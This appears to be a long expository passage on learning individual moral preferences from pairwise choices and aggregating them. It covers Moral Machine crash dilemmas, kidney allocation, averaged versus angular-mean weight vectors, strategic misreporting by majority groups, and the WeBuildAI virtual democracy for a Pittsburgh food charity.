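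In 22,451 answers from American visitors, they also found that people took longer over dilemmas where the model's prediction was close to 50%. This suggests that the score differences correspond to something in people's minds. Kim and colleagues propose using response times when fitting the model, since a quick answer suggests a large difference in value. That might eventually help separate strong feelings from consistent answers.

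The normal distribution is a convenient assumption, but Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, doubts that it describes society. It implies that individuals cluster around the group's norm and that very few are far from it. This assumption strongly influences the estimates when each person has given only a few answers. Sivill adapted the model to a German study in which people steered a virtual car towards one set of obstacles or another, and the adapted model predicted 82% of their decisions. This accuracy doesn't rule out the concern, because a model can be wrong about a small minority and still predict most answers.

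Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, used simulated Moral Machine participants to test the assumption that weights are normally distributed across a population. They gave the hierarchical model the population's true average and correlations, but in some populations the weights followed a skewed distribution. In these cases a neural network predicted individual decisions better than the hierarchical model. The network didn't model individuals, because adjusting it to each participant's eight answers had brought no significant benefit. So a program that has learned only what the population tends to choose can predict individuals' choices better than a model of each person's weights.

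### Principles that a weighted sum misses

A weighted sum can also go wrong because people don't simply add up features. To measure how much it misses, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used a neural network as a benchmark in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*. They fitted several models to 80% of about 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians, then tested the models on the rest.

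| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Every character counts equally | 57.1% |
| One weight for humans, another for animals | 63.0% |
| A separate weight for each type of character | 73.2% |
| The same, plus penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 76.3% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

The network's overall lead was only about one percentage point, but on some dilemmas it was much larger. In one, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and it can swerve and kill a cat that is crossing legally. The weighted sum predicted that 41% of people would save the woman, the network predicted 80%, and the actual figure was 78%. The weighted sum had added the penalty for swerving to the penalty for crossing illegally, and the total exceeded the difference in weight between the woman and the cat. Most people seem to ignore both factors when the choice is between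 a human and an animal.

Agrawal and colleagues found a similar pattern when the two sides differed mainly in age. They therefore added six yes-or-no features that indicate the kind of dilemma, such as humans against animals or old against young. The weighted sum then predicted 77.1% of decisions, almost as many as the network, and a person could still read its weights. The six features match the categories that the Moral Machine's designers used to generate dilemmas. Participants were never told about these categories, so their answers must have depended on the contrasts themselves. However, the features may work less well for dilemmas that don't fit a single category.

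Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths explain in a longer follow-up, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), why they compared the weighted sum with the network's predictions instead of with the raw answers. Among millions of dilemmas, the largest gaps between the weighted sum and the raw answers are mostly flukes. In the most extreme case, the data showed over 99% of 649 participants letting the car kill four people to save a dog and three cats. Both the weighted sum and the network predicted the opposite, which suggests that the data were misleading. Using the network as a guide, the researchers found three subtler effects and confirmed them in new, preregistered experiments. One was that people are less inclined to prefer humans over animals when the humans are criminals.

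All of this concerns pooled answers, and each person's principles may be simpler. Suppose half the visitors always save humans over animals and ignore traffic law, while the other half always save whoever is crossing legally and ignore species. Each visitor tosses a coin when their criterion doesn't apply. With no crossing signal, 75% of visitors save a human over an animal. Between two humans, 75% save the one who is crossing legally. A pooled Bradley-Terry model multiplies these two 3-to-1 odds and predicts that 90% of visitors will save a legally crossing human over an illegally crossing animal, when in fact all visitors do. The researcher would have to add an interaction between species and legality to the model, although no visitor's principles contain one.

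### Rules that put one feature first

One alternative to adding up weights is to compare the options on the most important feature first and move to the next feature only if they tie. This is called a lexicographic rule because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter. "Women and children first" is an example. Mohsin, Kang and colleagues tested such rules on 673 people in *Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas*. They asked each participant who should get the only life jacket on a crashing plane. The candidates differed in seven features, including age, health, income and chance of survival, and each person's rankings contained 30 pairwise comparisons.

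Each participant's best-fitting lexicographic rule reproduced about 80% of their comparisons on average. Mohsin and colleagues took this as a sign that people may actually decide this way. This is weak evidence, because seven features can be ordered in 5,040 ways and each can count in either direction, which gives 645,120 possible rules. Even if a person had answered at random, one of those rules would match their 30 answers fairly well.

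A better test is to predict people's answers to comparisons the program had not seen. On these, the lexicographic rules were right 62% of the time, logistic regression (the weighted sum with Bradley-Terry probabilities) 64%, decision trees 64% and neural networks 64% to 65%. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The more flexible models had fitted the known answers much better, up to 90% for the larger network, but they lost that advantage on new ones. Thirty answers per person were too few to determine which kind of rule people used.

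Even with more answers, it might be hard to distinguish a weighted sum from a lexicographic rule, which chooses the option that is ahead on the most important feature that differs. If features take whole values from 0 to 9, a weighted sum with weights 100, 10 and 1 always gives the same result as the lexicographic rule. Yet a person who refuses to trade a life for any amount of money holds a different principle from someone who would do so for a high enough price. The two would disagree only in cases with far larger numbers than those in the questionnaire.

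Mohsin and colleagues also asked participants how important each feature was to them. These statements matched the fitted rules only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Lexicographic rules built from the stated order reproduced 65% of the comparisons, against 80% for the best fitted rules. The researchers concluded that dilemmas reveal a person's priorities better than direct questions do. But they selected the fitted rules to match those same answers, so a fairer benchmark is the fitted rules' 62% on new comparisons. By that standard, people's own statements did about as well, although the test of those statements still used the answers to choose the direction in which each feature counts.

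### How people say they decide

Interviews can provide evidence about people's reasoning that their choices alone can't. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports the kidney interviews that Flanigan and Si later searched for signs of indecision. The 20 participants were Americans from the general public, and their answers offer some support for the idea that people use weights. When shown descriptions of five ways of deciding, many chose the one that gives features weights and compares the totals, though they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much.

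Their explanations of actual decisions were often incompatible with a weighted sum. Ten of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature. Some considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, and one explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Several had heard in the introduction that patients usually survive 5 to 10 years on dialysis, and they considered waiting time only once it reached that range. Others ignored small differences, counted the features in each patient's favour or let one feature determine how much another mattered. Two participants, for example, cared about dependents only if the dependents or the patient were young.

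One participant looked at the expected years of life first and turned to the number of dependents only if the years were close. This sounds sensible, but no system of scores can represent it. Suppose "close" means within five years, and consider three patients:

- J would gain 20 years and has no dependents.
- K would gain 16 years and has one dependent.
- L would gain 12 years and has two dependents.

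J and K are close on years, so K wins because of the dependent. K and L are also close, so L wins. But J and L are eight years apart, so J beats L. The participant's preferences form a cycle, like the majority's in Condorcet's paradox, although only one person is involved. Scores can't form a cycle, so a program that assigns each patient a score will treat at least one of these considered answers as a mistake.

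People can also give a factor the same weight for different reasons. Some participants favoured patients who had waited longer because they assumed those patients were in more urgent need, some because those patients had suffered longer on dialysis, and some because it's fair to serve people in order. These reasons would lead to different decisions about a patient who has waited for years but is medically stable, and a questionnaire that never mentions urgency can't reveal the difference. Similarly, some participants counted heavy drinking against a patient because it suggested the new kidney would be damaged, and others because they held the patient responsible for past conduct.

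We shouldn't assume these explanations show how people actually decide. Keswani and colleagues noticed that participants often confused the strategy they had used with the policy they would recommend, and that while explaining themselves, four of the 20 changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. A person may also decide by instinct and find reasons afterwards. Still, a designer who wants to act on people's considered principles has reason to care about the policy people would recommend, even if they didn't use it to make their own choices.

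### Processing features before comparing options

Cousins and colleagues built a model that makes room for some of these habits. It has two stages. In the first, it converts each feature separately with a curve that it fits to the person's answers. In the second, it adds up the converted values and compares the two totals:

P(x over y) = σ( [h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …] − [h₁(y₁) + h₂(y₂) + …] )

Here x₁ and x₂ are the features of option x, h₁ and h₂ are the fitted curves, and σ is an S-shaped function such as the logistic. If all the curves are straight lines through zero, their slopes are the weights and the model reduces to the ordinary weighted sum. For somebody who cares only whether a patient has any dependents, the curve for the number of dependents would jump between 0 and 1 and then stay flat. The model can also use a different set of curves depending on the value of another feature, which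 allows some interactions. The researchers required every curve to run in one direction only, so that more of a feature can't help a patient at first and hurt later.

They tested the model on answers from Boerstler and colleagues' two studies of repeated kidney decisions, fitting it to 70% of each person's answers and predicting the rest. They also simulated people who followed rules taken from the interviews.

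| Model | Smaller study (15 people) | Larger study (40 people) | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

For real people, the two-stage model was at most one percentage point better than the weighted sum. The advantage was larger for simulated people, who by design used thresholds and similar rules. Real people may rely on such rules less than the interviews suggest, or the rules may seldom change the answers to the questions in the dataset.

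The fitted curves show differences between the models that the accuracy figures don't. For one participant in the smaller study, the two-stage model was right 78% of the time and the weighted sum 76%. In both, dependents and alcohol mattered most and past crimes hardly mattered. But in the two-stage model, having one dependent instead of none made a large difference, a second made little, and life expectancy counted only when the patient had no dependents. These claims would change the decision for many patients with dependents. The two-point difference in accuracy is too small to establish them by itself, because each model's accuracy varied by about 4 or 5 points between random splits of the data.

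Simulated people allow a cleaner check because the researchers know the true rule. One simulated person gave a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to any patient with dependents, and a point to anyone who had waited more than six years, with some random noise added. The two-stage model recovered the jumps at one dependent and at six years, and it was right 76% of the time. The weighted sum was right 74% of the time, but its smooth slopes bore little resemblance to the rule.

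The two-stage model still gives each patient a score, so it can't represent the participant whose preferences were circular or the ones who ignored small differences between patients. Cousins and colleagues say that their conditions describe an ideal people would want to follow, and acknowledge that real decisions often depart from it. Whether a designer should remove a circular preference is partly a moral question. The participant might be grateful for the correction, or might insist that a difference of four years of life is too small to matter.

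### Accurate predictions from the wrong principle

Different principles can predict equally well because most cases don't distinguish between them. If two models agree on 95% of the test questions, their accuracies can't differ by more than five percentage points. The disputed cases are often close calls that people answer inconsistently, so the actual gap will usually be much smaller. That inconsistency also limits the accuracy of even a model with exactly the right principle.

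Collecting more answers of the same kind may not reveal a person's weights. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, prove that a program can efficiently learn from a person's answers to random questions to predict their answers to further questions drawn the same way. But for many ways of drawing the questions, the program can't recover the weights without strong extra assumptions, even if the person's preferences are a weighted sum and every answer is free of error.

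For example, Ana values a decade of life at 6 years of waiting, and Ben values it at 2. If every pair of patients in the questionnaire breaks even at a rate below 2 or above 6, they will give identical answers. A program could predict all those answers correctly without detecting that Ana and Ben differ. It would then have to guess how each would choose between patients A and B, whose break-even rate is 3. Ge and colleagues show that a program that chooses its own questions can recover the weights efficiently, since it can include pairs with break-even rates between 2 and 6.

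The same idea could help separate a weighted sum from a threshold rule. A designer would fit both models to a person's answers, find pairs of patients for which the models predict different choices, and ask the person about those pairs. For the person with the flat curve for dependents, a good question would compare a patient with three dependents to one with a single dependent and slightly more life to gain. The designer could learn more from a few dozen such questions than from another thousand random ones. Agrawal and colleagues used this kind of targeted test on whole populations in preregistered experiments, but the studies of individual kidney decisions used questions that earlier researchers had chosen for other purposes.

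A model is easier to check when people can read its formula, but as Keswani and colleagues write, "interpretability by itself does not imply alignment with human decision-making". Ben can read a weight of 2 on decades of life and object to it, but the weight may not reflect what he believes. It may only be the slope of the straight line that best approximates a rule he would describe quite differently.

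How much this matters depends on how the designer plans to use the model. Accurate predictions may be enough if the designer only uses fitted models to vote on cases like those in the questionnaire. But the weights have to be right if the designer wants to explain a decision to a patient who was turned down, apply the model to unfamiliar cases, or combine the weights with other people's. A high score on held-out answers doesn't show that the weights are right.

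## Averaging the learned weights

The simplest way to combine people's weight vectors is to average them, one feature at a time. Ana's weights are (6, 1) and Ben's and Cal's are (2, 1), so the average is (3.33, 1). With these weights, patient A scores 7.67 and patient B scores 7.33, so A gets the organ. The average is itself a weight vector, which a machine can apply instantly to any later case. Anyone can also see from it that a decade of life counts as much as 3.3 years of waiting.

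### From 18 million answers to one vector

Noothigattu and colleagues built their system this way from the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas, using 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors, or about 14 each. They described each outcome with 23 features, mostly counts of the different characters. They fitted a separate Thurstone-Mosteller model to each visitor and then averaged the 1.3 million weight vectors.

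Ideally, every visitor's model would vote on every dilemma, but a car whose brakes have failed has only a split second, too little time to collect 1.3 million votes. The researchers therefore replaced the models with one summary model that they could compute in advance. They saw no straightforward way to find the summary whose rankings best match the population's, so they matched the scores instead. They proved that the averaged weight vector comes closest to reproducing people's average score for every possible outcome.

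When a dilemma arises, the car multiplies each outcome's features by the averaged weights, adds the results, and picks the outcome with the highest total. Noothigattu and colleagues meant this only for cases where the car has no technical way to avoid the crash and the law does not settle what to do.

To test the summary, they generated 3,000 dilemmas and compared its choices with those of a slower method. The slower method drew visitors at random, ranked the options with each visitor's model, and then combined the rankings with a Borda count. The two methods chose the same winner in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten.

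These figures show that averaging rarely changed the outcome of a vote among the models. They don't show that the models represent the visitors, since nobody knows how the visitors would have voted on those dilemmas. To test the learning step, the researchers simulated 20 people with known weights and checked how often the fitted models elected the same option out of five as the true ones:

| Features | 30 comparisons per person | 100 comparisons per person |
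|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 20 | 74.6% | 88.2% |

Each Moral Machine model had more features than this but was learned from only 14 answers, fewer than half of the 30 comparisons. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 may be too few to model individuals accurately, but they expect much of the noise to cancel out across so many people. Averaging should cancel random errors, but it would not remove a mistake that most visitors share.

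The simulations were also favourable to averaging because all the simulated people had weights drawn from a single bell curve around a common average. None of the tests involved a population split into opposing camps.

### Why the voting rules agree

Voting rules can elect different winners from the same ballots, as they did with the 21 voters in the earlier example. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this problem disappears once a summary model supplies the ballots. Their proof uses a relation between options that they call swap dominance. Option S swap-dominates option T if every ranking with S above T is at least as common as the same ranking with S and T exchanged. This is an example with three options:

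| Ranking with S above T | Share of people | Same ranking with S and T exchanged | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, T, U | 30% | T, S, U | 20% |
| S, U, T | 20% | T, U, S | 10% |
| U, S, T | 12% | U, T, S | 8% |

S is ahead in every row, so it swap-dominates T. No voting rule can then elect T without S if it is monotonic, meaning that moving up on people's ballots never hurts an option, and neutral, meaning that it ignores the options' names. Suppose such a rule did elect T without S, and we exchanged S and T on the ballots of the extra 10% in the top row and the extra 10% and 4% in the other rows. Each change raises T and lowers S, so by monotonicity T should still win and S should still lose. But we now have the original election with the two names exchanged, so by neutrality S should win and T should lose, which is a contradiction.

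In the Thurstone-Mosteller model, each option's score varies around its own mean, and the spread is the same for all options. An option with a higher mean therefore swap-dominates every option with a lower one, so the option with the highest mean wins, or at least ties, under every monotonic and neutral rule that treats voters equally. Most common rules meet these conditions, including the Borda count and counting first places. The same result holds for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. The car can therefore choose the option with the highest score under the averaged weights without holding a vote, because that option would win or tie under any of these rules.

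The Borda count also becomes consistent. Earlier, adding patients C and D to the waiting list moved the organ from B to A. When the rankings come from the summary model, the Borda winner stays the same when the other options change.

But the theorem is about the summary model's electorate, which can be very different from the real one. The model gives each option one typical score with random variation around it, so the distribution of scores has a single peak and can't represent two camps. Suppose 55% of people count only decades of life gained and 45% count only years waited, each with a weight of 4. The averaged weights are (2.2, 1.8).

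| Patient | Decades gained | Years waited | Score from the 55% | Score from the 45% | Score under the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 4 | 1 | 16 | 4 | 10.6 |
| N | 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 9.4 |
| V | 3 | 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

In the real population, M has 55% of first places, beats both rivals head-to-head and wins the Borda count. Averaging the weights selects V instead. With the spread that Noothigattu and colleagues used, the summary model implies that 92% of people prefer V to M, when the true figure is 45%. V may well be the better choice, since it is a decent compromise and has the highest total score, but a designer could not defend it by claiming that any voting rule would have elected it.

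Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a mixture of models could summarise the population more accurately. It could represent the two camps, but the theorem would no longer apply and the designer would have to choose a voting rule after all.

Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extended the theorem to other criteria for calling one option better than another. One is that a majority prefers it. Another is position dominance, which means that at least as many people rank it first as rank the other first, at least as many rank it in the top two, and so on down the list. They also allowed scores to follow many distributions besides the normal. The option with the best parameter, usually the highest mean, still wins in all these cases, and they argue that this agreement justifies choosing it.

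The definitions can conflict when a population is not described by the summary model. In an example from the same paper, a majority of such a population of 11 prefers option a to option b, while b is ahead of a on position. The definitions agree about the summary model because it contains no pattern of disagreement that could make them differ, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the public would accept the result.

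### The case for adding people's scores

There is a better argument for averaging that doesn't depend on voting. If one unit of score means the same for everyone, we can add people's scores, and for weighted sums the total is easy to find:

w₁ · x + w₂ · x + … + wₙ · x = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) · x

The right-hand side is n times the score of x under the averaged weights, so averaging the vectors in advance always selects the option with the highest total. The averaged weights favour patient A because Ana's margin exceeds Ben's and Cal's combined.

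Harsanyi's theorem gives a group a reason to add its members' scores. It applies if the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, and if everyone follows expected utility theory, in which a gamble's value is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values.

These assumptions rule out rules such as maximin, which judges an option by its lowest score. Suppose there are three policies. The first scores 10 for Ana and 0 for Ben, the second scores 0 for Ana and 10 for Ben, and the third scores 5 for both. Under maximin, these policies are worth 0, 0 and 5. If a coin toss decides between the first two, Ana and Ben each expect a score of 5, so both are indifferent between the coin toss and the third policy. The group must then be indifferent too, which would make the coin toss worth 5. But under expected utility theory, a coin toss between two policies worth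 0 is itself worth 0. A weighted sum avoids this contradiction because it gives the coin toss the same value either way, and Harsanyi proved that no other kind of rule does.

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a group may reasonably prefer the coin toss. If two patients have equal claims to one organ, many people think it fairer to draw lots than to just give it to one of them, even though only one patient gets it either way. A group that follows expected utility theory can't have this preference unless it treats the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome.

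Harsanyi's argument also needs scores that reflect how people compare gambles, but the size of a fitted weight vector reflects how consistently a person answers questions about outcomes that involve no risk. The theorem might justify adding people's scores if they met its conditions, but it doesn't show that fitted weights meet them.

### Choosing a scale for each person

The designer still has to decide how large each person's weights should be, since rescaling one person's weights can change the outcome. One natural choice is to give everyone a weight vector of the same length, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Ana's vector has length √37, or about 6.08, and Ben's and Cal's each have length √5, or about 2.24. Dividing each vector by its length gives Ana the weights (0.99, 0.16) and the other two (0.89, 0.45). The average is now (0.93, 0.35), which makes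 a decade of life worth 2.6 years of waiting instead of 3.3. Since A and B break even at 3, the organ now goes to B.

The lengths of the weight vectors depend on the units of the features, even though making them equal may look fairer. If the hospital records life gained in years, Ana's weights become (0.6, 1) and Ben's and Cal's each become (0.2, 1). Scaling these vectors to length 1 before averaging gives the organ to A again.

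| Method | Averaged weights | Years of waiting equal to a decade of life | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the raw weights | (3.33, 1) | 3.3 | A |
| Scale to length 1, with life in decades | (0.93, 0.35) | 2.6 | B |
| Scale to length 1, with life in years | (0.30, 0.94) | 3.2 | A |

The raw average doesn't depend on the units in this way, but it does depend on how consistently people answered. This problem is worse in the Moral Machine data, because 14 answers are usually too few to give finite estimates of 23 weights. Unless the program limits the size of the weights, the length of a visitor's vector, and therefore the visitor's influence on the average, depends on when the program stops searching, which would be hard to justify.

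A designer could ask people how strongly they feel, or rescale everyone's scores to have the same spread over a standard set of patients. The second method would at least give the same answer whether a feature is measured in decades or in years. But choosing the standard set is another judgement about whose preferences should count for more, because people would get smaller weights if the features they care most about vary a lot within the set.

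### What a minority gets from the average

Averaging may not give groups influence in proportion to their size, even when all the vectors have the same length. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a population of two groups in which members of the same group all agree. They gave both groups' vectors length 1 and asked how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree.

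How often two people disagree depends on the angle between their weight vectors. A person's preference between two options depends on the difference between the options' features, which we can draw as an arrow. The person prefers one option if the arrow points to one side of the line perpendicular to their weight vector, and the other option if it points to the other side. Two people disagree only if the arrow falls between their lines. If every direction is equally likely, the share of cases in which they disagree is the angle between their vectors divided by 180 degrees.

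The averaged vector lies somewhere between the two groups' vectors. It sides with the minority in exactly those cases where it disagrees with the majority, so:

minority's share of disputed cases = (angle from majority to average) / (angle from majority to minority)

For a minority of 30%, the results are:

| Angle between the groups | Share of all cases in dispute | Angle from majority to average | Minority's share of disputed cases |
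|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 17.0° | 28.3% |
| 90° | 50% | 23.2° | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 25.3° | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 18.8° | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0° | 0% |

The minority's share is below 30% at every angle and shrinks as the angle between the groups grows. At 150 degrees, most of the minority's vector points against the majority's. That part shortens the average without turning it, and the average's length doesn't affect any ranking. Only the small sideways part of the minority's vector changes the average's direction.

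This is strange for a method of compromise, because the minority loses most when it has the most at stake. In a town that averages people's proposals for dividing a budget, a 30% minority that wants everything spent on parks gets 30% of the money for parks. But a hospital has to give a kidney to one patient, so averaging people's weights doesn't average their choices.

The worst rows of the table occur only when groups disagree about whether something counts for or against an option, not just about how much it counts. If all weights are positive, as in the organ example, the angle between the groups' vectors can't exceed 90 degrees, so a 30% minority wins at least 25.8% of disputes. Ana's vector is only 17 degrees from Ben's. Larger angles can arise in the crash dilemmas, where one group may want the car to favour passengers and another may want it to favour pedestrians.

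Feffer and colleagues assume that everyone in a group is alike to keep the analysis simple, though they expect the problem to persist when people within a group differ. The exact percentages depend more on the assumption that every direction is equally likely. If the average agreed with the minority in most hospital decisions, the minority would do better than in the table, but with a different mix of decisions it could do worse.

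### Why groups might misreport their weights

The table assumes that both groups are honest. Feffer and colleagues also treated the process as a game in which each group can report any vector of length 1 and wants the average to be as close as possible to its true vector.

Suppose a 70% majority cares only about how many lives the car saves, and the other 30% care only about who was crossing legally. Their true vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 90 degrees apart. If both groups report truthfully, the average is (0.7, 0.3). But the majority can report (0.90, −0.43), pretending to count legal crossing against pedestrians. The average is then 0.7 × (0.90, −0.43) + 0.3 × (0, 1), or about (0.63, 0). Legality no longer has any weight, so the car does exactly what the majority wants.

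Feffer and colleagues proved that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average point in the majority's true direction. A minority with share α can turn the average away from the majority's report by at most the angle whose sine is α/(1 − α). For a 30% minority, this angle is 25.4 degrees, so the majority can offset the minority's pull by shifting its own report up to 25.4 degrees the other way.

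A Nash equilibrium is a pair of reports from which neither group could gain by changing its own report alone. In every equilibrium of this game, the majority wins every disputed case. For a 30% minority, equilibria exist only if the groups are less than 154.6 degrees apart. At wider angles, at least one group always has a reason to change its report, so the result depends on who changes last. The range of angles without an equilibrium grows as the groups become closer in size.

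Feffer and colleagues argue informally that this does not require a conspiracy. Each member of the majority has the same reason to exaggerate, provided they know the groups' sizes and what the average is likely to be. Moral Machine visitors knew neither, and they answered questions about dilemmas instead of reporting weights. Exaggerating would be easier for a few dozen stakeholders in a local allocation system, who may know each other's views and can answer comparisons as if their own were more extreme.

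Limiting everyone to vectors of length 1 at least prevents one person from dominating the average. If designers average raw weights, a person with large enough weights can turn the average in any direction. Someone who strictly follows a simple rule when answering hundreds of questions may get weights that large without trying to cheat.

Feffer and colleagues considered taking the median of each weight, which would always let the majority win. They also considered using the weight vector of one randomly drawn person. This would give the minority a 30% chance of getting its way and would give nobody a reason to lie, but the outcome would depend heavily on who was drawn.

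### Averaging angles instead

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (*The End Justifies the Mean*, 2026) looked for a single weight vector that treats minorities better. They replaced the ordinary average with an angular mean. For vectors of length 1, the ordinary average points in the direction that minimizes the sum of squared straight-line distances to everyone's vectors. The angular mean is the direction that minimizes the sum of squared angles instead, with each group counted according to its size.

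With two groups φ degrees apart and a minority share of α, the angular mean lies α × φ degrees from the majority's vector. By the formula above, the minority then wins exactly a share α of the disputed cases. A 30% minority wins 30% of them whether the groups are 60 or 150 degrees apart. At 150 degrees, the angular mean is 45 degrees from the majority's vector, compared with 18.8 for the ordinary average.

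Baharav and colleagues proved that, for any number of groups, the angular mean is at most (1 − α) × 180 degrees from a group with share α. They show that if it were farther away, some direction on the other side of that group would have a smaller sum of squared angles. Each group therefore agrees with the resulting rankings on at least a share α of all pairs of options in the long run.

This guarantee is weaker than the result for two groups because it counts every pair, not only the disputed ones. It requires the combined rule to agree with a 30% minority on at least 30% of all pairs, but even a coin toss would agree with that minority on about half. The ordinary average violates the guarantee for such a minority only when the groups are more than about 146 degrees apart. If the groups are exact opposites, it agrees with the majority on every pair and with the minority on none.

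The proof assumes that the options' features are spherically symmetric, which means options at the same distance from the centre are equally likely in every direction. This would be true if the features were independent and followed bell curves with the same spread. Real patients probably don't fit this exactly, because their features are related. Older patients, for example, tend to gain fewer years of life. Baharav and colleagues tried other distributions in simulations, and the angular mean still gave people their proportional share.

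Like the average of vectors of length 1, the angular mean gives patient B the organ if the hospital measures life in decades and patient A if it measures life in years. The guarantee can't cover both results, because it assumes that the features are spherically symmetric, and that can be true in at most one of these units.

The guarantee applies to the average over many decisions, but no fixed weight vector can ensure proportionality within every batch it ranks. Suppose two groups have opposite vectors and the features of all the patients on one day lie along a line. Any weight vector that ranks these patients must put them in one order or the reverse, so one group agrees with the order of every pair and the other with none. Baharav and colleagues show that such shortfalls shrink as batches get larger, roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of options. The shortfall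 can therefore still be large when a car chooses between two outcomes.

No known formula gives the angular mean for many groups in many dimensions, so a program has to search for it, usually starting from the ordinary average. The search may not find the best direction, but a small error has little effect. If the program ends up 2 degrees away from the true angular mean, no group's agreement falls by more than 2/180, or about 1% of pairs.

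Baharav and colleagues compared the methods on learned weights from three earlier projects, treating every voter as a separate group:

| Data | Voters | Average angle between two voters | Largest angle | Angle between ordinary average and angular mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | 137 | 21° | 54° | 0.03° |
| Kidney allocation | 404 | 57° | 147° | 1.2° |
| Food donation | 19 | 62° | 110° | 1.1° |

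The two methods gave almost identical results because people's weights were so similar. This similarity may also help explain why averaging so rarely changed the winner in the 2018 tests. But models that pull each person's estimated weights towards the group's make people look more alike than they are, so some of the similarity could come from the learning step.

The kidney data also show how little proportionality guarantees a single voter. With 404 voters, it entitles each one to agree with the combined rule on only 1 in 404 pairs. The voter who did worst under the ordinary average agreed with it on about a third of pairs, which is 134 times that entitlement but still worse than a coin toss.

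To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only the two features on which voters differed most. The ordinary average then gave the worst-off voter in the kidney data 0.3 times the proportional share, while the angular mean gave 3.3 times. In the Moral Machine data, the figures were 0.4 and 1.9. A Borda count for each batch did better than both, with 11 in the kidney data and 4.5 in the Moral Machine data, because it isn't limited to one weight vector. But when the researchers selected small sets of voters in widely separated clusters, the Borda count and the ordinary average often fell below the proportional share, while the angular mean did not.

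A designer who prefers the angular mean must give up maximising total welfare. The angular mean ignores the lengths of people's vectors, so Ana has no more influence than Ben even if her larger weights mean that more is at stake for her. Baharav and colleagues accept that the ordinary average may be the right choice when the size of the scores matters, and they offer theirs for cases where only the rankings matter.

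The angular mean doesn't remove the incentive to misreport either. In the example with lives and legality, the angular mean of the honest vectors is 27 degrees from the majority's vector. If the majority reports a vector 38.6 degrees from its true one, on the side away from the minority's, the angular mean matches the majority's true vector, and the minority again wins none of the disputed cases.

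## Letting the learned models vote on each case

In virtual democracy, the designer keeps each person's weight vector instead of merging them into one. When a new case comes up, each person's model ranks the options, and a voting rule combines the rankings. For patients A and B, Ana's model ranks A first, and Ben's and Cal's models rank B first. B gets the organ by two votes to one, whereas averaging the raw weights gave it to A.

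The vote depends only on how each model orders the patients, so the hospital no longer has to choose a scale for each person. But Ana's margin of 3 now counts for no more than Ben's margin of 1.

The hospital also gets a record of who disagreed. It can see that one of the three models favoured patient A, and after a hundred cases it can check whether Ana was outvoted in most of them.

### A food charity's virtual democracy

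412 Food Rescue is a charity in Pittsburgh that finds recipients for surplus food, which volunteers then deliver. On a busy day, each of its dispatchers had to place more than 100 donations, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the food. The charity wanted an algorithm that would reduce the workload and spread donations more fairly. Designing it meant deciding how far volunteers should drive to reach needier neighbourhoods.

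*WeBuildAI* (2019) describes how Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year building a virtual democracy to make that decision. They learned 23 models, one for each of 3 employees, 8 recipient organisations, 6 volunteers and 6 donors. The people who eat the food did not take part, so the recipient organisations' staff had to represent them.

Each participant first compared 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients. Eight features described each choice, including travel time, the poverty rate of the neighbourhood and the number of weeks since the last donation. The program fitted a weighted sum to the answers using the Thurstone-Mosteller model. Fifteen participants then wrote a scoring rule by hand, giving points to each feature, and 13 made another 50 to 100 comparisons to update their fitted model. The researchers then showed these 15 people both their models without saying which was which,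 and asked them to choose the one that represented them better.

Ten people chose the fitted model and five chose the rule they had written. On 50 new comparisons, the fitted models matched people's answers 83% of the time on average, and the handwritten rules matched them 78% of the time. But the director of a shelter and food pantry chose his own rule, which matched 76% of his answers, over a fitted model that matched 90%. He thought policy should come from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers.

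The two methods could also bring out different priorities in the same person. One employee's handwritten rule favoured poor neighbourhoods, while her comparisons, which reminded her of daily operations, put more weight on travel time. She found the handwritten rule appealing but chose the fitted model, because she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice. A model's vote on someone's behalf can therefore depend on how the designer asked the questions.

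All but one of the participants thought that some groups should have more votes than others. Lee and colleagues averaged their proposals and divided each group's votes equally among its members:

| Group | Models | Votes out of 100 | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

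One employee therefore had as much influence as eight donors. Participants gave employees the most votes because employees run the operation and know the whole system. Even the donors wanted few votes for donors, whose involvement ends when the food leaves the building.

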